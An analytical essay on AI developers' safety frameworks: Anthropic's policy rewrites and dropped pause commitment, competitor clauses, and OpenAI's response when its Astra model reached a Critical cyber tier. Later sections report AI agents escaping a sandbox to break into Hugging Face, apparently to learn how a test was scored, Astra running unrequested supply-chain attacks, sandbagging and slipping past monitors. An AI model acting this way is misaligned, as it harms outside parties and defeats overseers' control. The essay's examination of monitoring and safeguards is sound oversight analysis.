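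METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. That evidence became available only after release. METR also warned that models could speed up research dramatically before they replaced people entirely. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the published version had no redactions.

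### OpenAI's self-improvement tier

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

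An intern of this kind is clearly not the superhuman scientist described in OpenAI's Critical level. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is near the level's other condition, a fivefold speed-up over 2024 sustained for several months, because what an assistant can do on its own does not show how much faster the whole organisation works. If developing a new generation of models took ten months in 2024, OpenAI would have to cut that to two. Cutting it to three would make development more than three times as fast but would not meet the condition.

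The condition that the speed must last for several months also delays the decision. At two months a generation, OpenAI could finish at least one new model before it had enough evidence to call the first one Critical. The condition keeps the company from halting over a brief burst of progress, but the delay is especially risky for this capability, because the danger is that progress becomes too fast to control.

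### Whether precaution depends on having the safeguard

Sceptics suspect that developers treat a model as having reached the next tier as a precaution when the safeguard is ready, but ask for proof when it is not. Anthropic has conceded that this incentive exists. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the company rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached the higher thresholds. Doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

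The 2026 determinations fit this suspicion fairly well. The table shows Anthropic's decisions on Mythos 5 and what its policy requires of the company alone at each threshold, as Williams and Freund describe it. The high-stakes sabotage threshold covers models that staff rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to do lasting damage.

| Threshold | Anthropic's decision | What it requires of Anthropic |
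|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Treated as reached | ASL-3 protections, already in use |
| High-stakes sabotage | Reached | A written account of the model's abilities and of how the company monitors it |
| CB-2, new weapons | Not reached, but near the border | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Automated research | Not reached | Work towards the company's published safety goals |

Anthropic declared that the model had reached the two thresholds whose requirements it could already meet. It would have classed Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", but when the model was near the border of CB-2, it left it below the line. Its extra precautions included classifiers, which it knew how to build. They did not include security against states, which it could not quickly provide, although CB-2 concerns the kind of well-resourced group most able to steal a model.

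Anthropic also revised the CB-2 definition two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, which looks bad. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the previous model, thezvi argued that the older wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, and that the new one counts only replacing world-class specialists, which is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would materially help expert teams, which is close to the wording it had just dropped. The company said the new definition better matches the danger it is worried about. That may be true, since "significant help" could describe many ordinary research tools, but a company that wanted to avoid finding that its model had reached the tier would have made the same change.

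Yet the last column of the table also counts against the suspicion. By June, declaring CB-2 would not have forced Anthropic to halt, because it had removed that consequence in February, so it had less to gain from a negative finding than under the old policy. It still had some reasons to avoid a declaration, since it uses the same threshold in the framework it wrote to comply with California and EU law, and a declaration would have drawn attention to its lack of security against states. But it published the evidence against its own conclusion and restricted the public model more than its finding required. OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity although its framework had not specified the safeguards for that level.

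Some of the pattern also has innocent explanations. Higher thresholds are harder to reach, so the same test result leaves a lower probability that the model has reached the threshold. With a prior of 10 per cent instead of 30, a pass on the test in the earlier example raises that probability to only about 17 per cent. A company that already has the safeguards can also reasonably skip a long argument about whether it needs them, as Anthropic says it sometimes does.

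The Opus 4.6 decision is a better test, because Anthropic made it shortly before the February rewrite, while the old policy still required the company to treat a model as having reached the next tier unless it could show otherwise. That tier required a written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. A survey whose lowest answer was "below 50 per cent" could not show this on its own, so the company seems to have applied a looser standard than the one it had written. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The report covered much of what the written case would have, so Anthropic did a good part of that work without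 declaring that the model had reached the tier.

METR has suggested giving staff a lower option, such as "very unlikely" (below a 1 per cent chance), and tracking earlier indicators, such as the efficiency of new algorithms and research spending. Before it tests a model, a company could also write down the probability at which it will act for each threshold. Outsiders could then see whether it had raised the figure for the tiers it was not ready to meet.

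## Rewriting or waiving the requirement before it applies

A developer that cannot meet a safeguard requirement can change the requirement rather than dispute its own test results. Wisconsin's legislature had to vote to repeal the state's mining moratorium, but a company can amend its own safety framework without the consent of any regulator or rival. Anthropic amended its requirements slightly in May 2025 and much more substantially in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Other developers have kept their requirements but reserved the right to relax them if a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards.

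### The ASL-3 change of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement by changing a footnote, and called the revision minor. The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the requirement.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought that too few employees were able to steal the weights for insider theft to affect the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, but with those models the company was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

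The comparison with jailbreaks is weak because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but cannot undo a theft. The point about the small number of people is stronger, provided the company screens them well.

Outsiders can't tell whether ASL-3 would have been late without the change. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that staff had been confused about what ASL-3 security required. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, while a more ambitious one was beyond what the company could reasonably achieve. The new footnote moved the published standard towards the achievable interpretation.

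Anthropic had also changed requirements that it had just failed to meet. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy. The policy version it published that day extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but the case shows how easily a company can use its failure to meet a requirement as a reason to loosen it.

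### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, described the policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Anthropic no longer promised to stop if its safeguards fell short.

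Anthropic gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. The political climate had turned against regulation, with governments favouring competitiveness and growth over safety. And the requirements for the most capable models were very hard for one company to meet alone. RAND, for example, had judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would produce evidence of danger, and that this evidence would persuade governments and competitors to help with safeguards no company could provide alone. But the tests were ambiguous and the government was unreceptive, so Anthropic would have to stop by itself while others continued. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that a company that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had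 not yet arisen.

The argument depends most on how difficult the safeguards are, because a company that can meet a standard alone doesn't need help from governments. The SL5 example is weaker than it looks because the company's new policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the thresholds on new biological weapons and automated research, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a more precise case. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing or by restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. This supports his view that the old rule would have been very burdensome, but a critic can answer that a conditional pause is meant for cases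 where the safeguard will be late.

Anthropic said it also rejected the option of defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that it could easily comply, because it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Such easy standards were what critics of undefined tiers feared most. Removing the requirement openly let outsiders see what had changed. But an easy standard would at least have remained binding, whereas Anthropic's only fixed requirement for the higher biological threshold is now ASL-3 protection over a wider range of uses.

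### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer that reaches the automated research threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the model has no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

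Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It would prefer that outside bodies, probably backed by national regulation, decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It may revise them but will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it. The first roadmap's goals included launching experimental projects to reach unprecedented levels of security and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems could search for threats.

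On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, but a company can take them without making a model harder to steal. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

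The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from the company's models. The report covers public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks and how its protections compare with its recommendations to the industry.

If the company concludes that the industry is creating high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards and what it has done to press for regulation. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Neither had that power under the 2025 policy.

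A report requires outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the automated research threshold, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive an almost complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers.

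### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic takes on obligations because of what its competitors are doing. Only two of them require a delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
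| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Nothing in the table requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic expects this situation, which is also the one in which a pause would hurt the company most.

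The burden of proof has also moved. Doubt about a model used to trigger the safeguards, but under the appendix, doubt about competitors leaves Anthropic free to continue. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. Evidence about every competitor is especially hard to get. If there are three competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all three do is about 51 per cent. With five competitors, it is about 33 per cent.

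A delay that begins while Anthropic is ahead also ends when its lead does. With T_C and T_S again standing for the months in which the capability and the safeguard arrive, let T_L be the month in which Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The earlier formula for the length of a halt then becomes

max(0, min(T_S, T_L) − T_C).

If the capability arrives in month 6, the safeguard arrives in month 30, and the lead ends in month 10, the halt lasts 4 months instead of 24.

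Both delay requirements apply only to highly capable models, so no finding about biological weapons can trigger them. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the commitments it still makes for itself, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

#### Later versions

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, but the delay conditions did not change. In April the company added that it remained free to stop in other circumstances and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It called this a clarification, since version 3.0 had never prevented it from pausing. The addition is a statement of intent that outsiders cannot hold the company to.

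The July version affects the delay conditions indirectly by changing the meaning of "highly capable". Suppose AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of AI progress stays the same. Anthropic now says its models would not have reached the threshold in that case. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, and it argues that a steady pace may just continue. This is a reasonable definition of the danger, but it means a company could automate much of its research without ever having to delay.

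The same version guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. It still gives the rest of those staff a version with few redactions, and it must now disclose every redaction in the public text.

### Competitor clauses

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic broadened this into a general competitor clause. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and was creating a serious risk. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest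 significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the new policy is much more permissive. Under the old clause, a competitor had to reach the threshold, or come close to it, before Anthropic could relax the requirement. Now Anthropic can reach the threshold first and continue development. Describing the same change, Williams and Freund write that the company used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

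Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clause closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
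3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser, because it makes the company's adoption of some recommended safeguards depend on other developers without specifying how many or which ones. Meta's framework of the same year builds the comparison into its threshold by classifying a model as Critical only if it would uniquely make a catastrophic outcome possible. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, Meta can conclude that its own model is no longer Critical, so the requirement no longer applies and Meta doesn't need to waive it.

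#### What the clauses permit at an undefined tier

These clauses work differently at an undefined tier. OpenAI, for example, cannot adjust a Critical standard that it has not written. But its framework requires a halt only until the company specifies that standard. The competitor's safeguards would be an obvious reference point, and OpenAI could set the standard slightly above them. It would still have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to meet the standard before continuing.

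| Text | What a competitor has to do first | What the developer could do at an undefined tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Reach the threshold, or nearly reach it, without equivalent safeguards | Continue with the safeguards it has, after acknowledging the danger and lobbying for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing | Continue unless one of the two delay conditions applies |
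| OpenAI, April 2025 | Build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Write a standard stricter than the competitor's, and meet it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Decline to adopt similar safeguards | Continue without a safeguard that it only recommends |
| Meta, 2025 | Make the same catastrophic outcome possible | Treat its own model as below Critical |

OpenAI's clause does not help the first company to reach a tier, because no competitor has yet gone ahead. Anthropic's remaining delay requirement is strictest when the company has a clear lead, so a leading developer would face a requirement under either policy. In a close race, OpenAI would have to halt until a competitor went ahead unsafely, while Anthropic could continue as soon as it judged that its lead was no longer significant.

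#### Small contributions to a large risk

Every competitor clause depends on an argument about marginal risk, the danger one company's model adds to what others have already created. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither of two companies runs an unprotected model, 2 per cent if one does and 2.5 per cent if both do. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only half a percentage point to the risk from the other's. If both go ahead for that reason, they create a 2.5 per cent risk that they could have avoided entirely by stopping together.

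OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than its competitor's limits this problem. If two companies both had that condition, the one with weaker safeguards could not lower them further. Only a developer without such a condition could lower the standard. But the others could then weaken their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the industry, which would allow large reductions if that company had almost none.

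### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so the dispute is over what its staff led people to expect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He had been asking because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. According to Habryka, some employees also said the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found consistent.

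This is one person's account of private conversations, but public statements support part of it. A critic once said the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied by quoting its commitment to pause scaling and said the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been explaining where the lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. thezvi found this unconvincing, since a reader would naturally take a commitment to pause under stated conditions to mean that the company would do so.

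Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, conceding that the policy's first version and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about AI safety, although he thought the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier had mattered more.

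Thomas said that staff could see early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, in March and May 2025, and the May version still described the policy as a public commitment. A company may reasonably keep a rule in force while it debates a replacement, and Thomas says there was no single moment when Anthropic decided to change course. But people outside the company who relied on the rule during that year did not know that its removal was under discussion.

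Karnofsky wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and says its main aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. METR's first description of such policies suggested an escape clause in case less careful companies rushed ahead. Karnofsky had also seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. However, Habryka's account is fairly specific, and Thomas's admission makes it hard to blame the whole misunderstanding on careless readers.

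Habryka and thezvi don't think Anthropic should have stopped merely because it had said it would. Habryka believes the company should stop scaling and campaign for a wider pause, but he considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both say a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve to lose trust for making it. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance rather than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He now thinks the company should say it "intends" to do things, not that it is committed to them.

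### Whether the rewrite makes Anthropic safer

Karnofsky's main argument on the merits is that requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 rules made many departments cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, and he doubts they would have cooperated as much otherwise. But he thinks the security expected at the higher tiers distorted the company's priorities and its assessment of its own models, because no plan could achieve that security in time. He expects the roadmap to improve on this because the teams that have to do the work helped judge what was possible.

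He also thinks a unilateral pause would fail as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argues that a company at the front of a race is better placed to propose that everyone stop. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances and has written some of them down privately, but he doesn't trust anyone to specify them well enough in advance to make them binding.

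There is little evidence on whether a pause would persuade anyone, since no leading developer had stopped for this reason when he wrote. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action. They expect that a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will not get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR made the related point that, without a fixed threshold that can temporarily stop development, danger may rise gradually without a single moment that sets off alarms.

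Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused, which they accept would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, in which Anthropic drops the commitment, explains why and publishes more about its risks. The change troubled them less than it did others because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

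That judgement explains much of the disagreement. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the rewrite removed a misleading claim, and the new reports are a gain. If there was even a modest chance that the old rule would have stopped it, the loss could be large, because the rule mattered most when the danger was greatest. thezvi adds that the old commitment had force because people would be angry if Anthropic broke it. He doubts that missing a non-binding goal would embarrass the company as much.

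Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more binding commitments of its own, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

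### Limits on the power to amend

The rewrite left the procedure for changing the policy almost unchanged, so the board still has to approve any amendment. Karnofsky says it is misleading to claim that the company can revise its commitments at any time, because the rewrite took a lot of time and effort, starting in February 2025. He wants amendments to meet some resistance, but less than this one did.

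Internal resistance, however, does not warn outsiders, since Anthropic may publish a change and apply it on the same day. A required notice period would warn them. If every loosening had needed six months' public notice, the May 2025 footnote would not have applied until that November, and ASL-3 would have started under the stricter security wording. The February 2026 rewrite would have taken effect in late August, so Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Mythos 5 in June under the old thresholds, with the commitment to pause still in force. Such a rule would sometimes make a company follow a bad requirement for another six months, but it need not delay changes that make requirements stricter.

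## What OpenAI did when its Astra model reached the Critical tier

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause by the time the company dropped it. OpenAI's rule was still in force in August 2026, when the company found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company stopped part of the work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and began releasing the model 27 days after its first public warning.

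| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | 0 |
| 18 August | Announced that it would revise the framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | 21 |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | 25 |
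| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra | 27 |

OpenAI was also slowing down for another reason that summer, so these dates do not show by themselves how much the tier stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their ability to attack software, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

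Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had turned off its usual production safeguards for the test. It later said, based on retrospective tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Its technical report acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided task by task what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

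OpenAI said on 1 September that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. It was easy to take the pause for a consequence of the Critical tier, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed it on 18 August alongside OpenAI's worries about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the week of 7 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The two causes cannot be separated completely, because the pause covered some of Astra's training and OpenAI gave its length but not its dates.

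### What the threshold triggered

OpenAI tied narrower measures to Astra's capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the model weights and more monitoring. OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It had reached its conclusion about the model the night before.

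By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the requirements and was continuing, but a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. For other models of similar strength, it required monitoring only during training and evaluation.

OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for more than two weeks. It restarted the largest on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements for the training environment. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

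Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI said from the start that it still intended to release Astra.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

The Critical level for cybersecurity mainly concerns attacks that a model makes without human help on unknown flaws in hardened systems. OpenAI set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On it, Astra gained control of the target far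 more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. Astra also found two unknown flaws and used them in a chain of attacks.

The threshold concerns unknown flaws, so tests on known ones are only indirect evidence. OpenAI's expert-led assessments are more relevant. In one, Astra built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The browser only had to open an HTML file for the attack to run commands on the machine. In another, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

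This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't quite establish that Astra met the definition. The framework's condition on unknown flaws requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described results for only a few. It also didn't say how much the experts contributed in the assessments they led. A company that wanted to avoid the tier could have disputed either point. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post that doubts several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment, mostly accepts that Astra was Critical.

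The timing is less reassuring. OpenAI formally declared the model Critical on the same day that it judged its safeguards sufficient, so it never officially had both a Critical model and inadequate safeguards. It did publish its doubts earlier, on 7 August, before it had the safeguards it wanted, which counts against the suspicion that developers take precautions only when they are ready for the consequences.

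### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people who would use Astra for attacks and against Astra launching attacks that nobody had asked for.

#### Misuse

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a successful jailbreak does not guarantee a working attack, so this estimate is only a rough guide to how much protection refusals give on their own.

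Refusals were one of several safeguards. OpenAI also used classifiers to look for abuse, trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky, and at first let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

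#### Unauthorised actions by the model

To see whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the attack had happened. It added honeypots, which are targets planted to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the honeypots in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested how the models responded after an automatic reviewer rejected one of their actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

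The value of a perfect score depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in this account. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of that size, and a model that misbehaves 14 per cent of the time has about the same chance of passing all 20 in a smaller set. The honeypots also imitated an incident that OpenAI already understood, so they were a better check for a repeat than for a new kind of misbehaviour.

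Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

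Both sets of results can be right, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have tried as often as Astra and failed more. But the British result weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, and makes the company's case depend more on the classifiers and monitoring.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly each word or part of a word it writes. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

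OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer could therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work. A rival that skips monitoring avoids this loss, so OpenAI was accepting a competitive disadvantage.

But Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought (the written reasoning that monitors read) and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

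OpenAI pointed out that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, or that it is better at concealing its behaviour. The LessWrong post similarly questions whether some of the apparent improvements are good news, and doubts OpenAI's claim that a new technique, recurrent depth, had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability.

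### Whether OpenAI halted further development

OpenAI cited the framework's threshold in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, and in the last it noted that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. It did not mention the call for a halt, nor did it cite its competitor clause to claim that a rival's conduct had released it from the rule.

One interpretation is that OpenAI complied. The clause requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI announced new security requirements along with its first warning. It then stopped the work that did not meet them. The work it allowed to continue had stronger protection than before, which is the aim of the framework's more general rule on Critical models. For the largest training run, OpenAI went further and waited until the new requirements were in place. Axios' first report described the slowdown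 as a requirement of the framework.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports a related defence from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He added that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long such efforts lasted. Both were judging whether OpenAI had acted responsibly, and it is easier to defend the claim that it had than the claim that it followed the clause exactly.

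The case that OpenAI broke the rule starts from the plain meaning of "halt further development". The company kept training and evaluating Astra during the 25 days when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and the clause contains no exception for work under interim controls. The 7 August requirements also dealt mainly with security and monitoring, but a Critical model needs protection against malicious users too. OpenAI did not publicly set out what all these safeguards had to achieve until 1 September, four days after it restarted its largest run.

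Even then, OpenAI published very little that could serve as a Critical standard. Its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing the most dangerous attacks with Astra, and had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would be good enough or how often the model could misbehave. The framework does not require the company to publish its standard, so it may have had a more detailed one internally. In that case, outsiders cannot tell when the standard was finished, and therefore when the halt should have ended.

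Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) read the framework more strictly, as committing OpenAI to pause model development at the Critical threshold. Axios, comparing OpenAI with Anthropic in August, wrote that "neither is stopping". Neither outlet accused OpenAI of breaking its rule, but if Fortune's description is right, a partial pause did not satisfy the framework.

How one resolves the dispute depends mainly on when the clause took effect and what it covered:

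| Reading of the clause | Result |
|---|---|
| It applies once OpenAI formally declares a model Critical | Met, but with no halt at all, since OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient on the same day |
| It applies from 7 August, to work that does not meet the new requirements | Met |
| It applies from 7 August, to all development of Astra until OpenAI specifies a full Critical standard | Broken, unless such a standard already existed internally |

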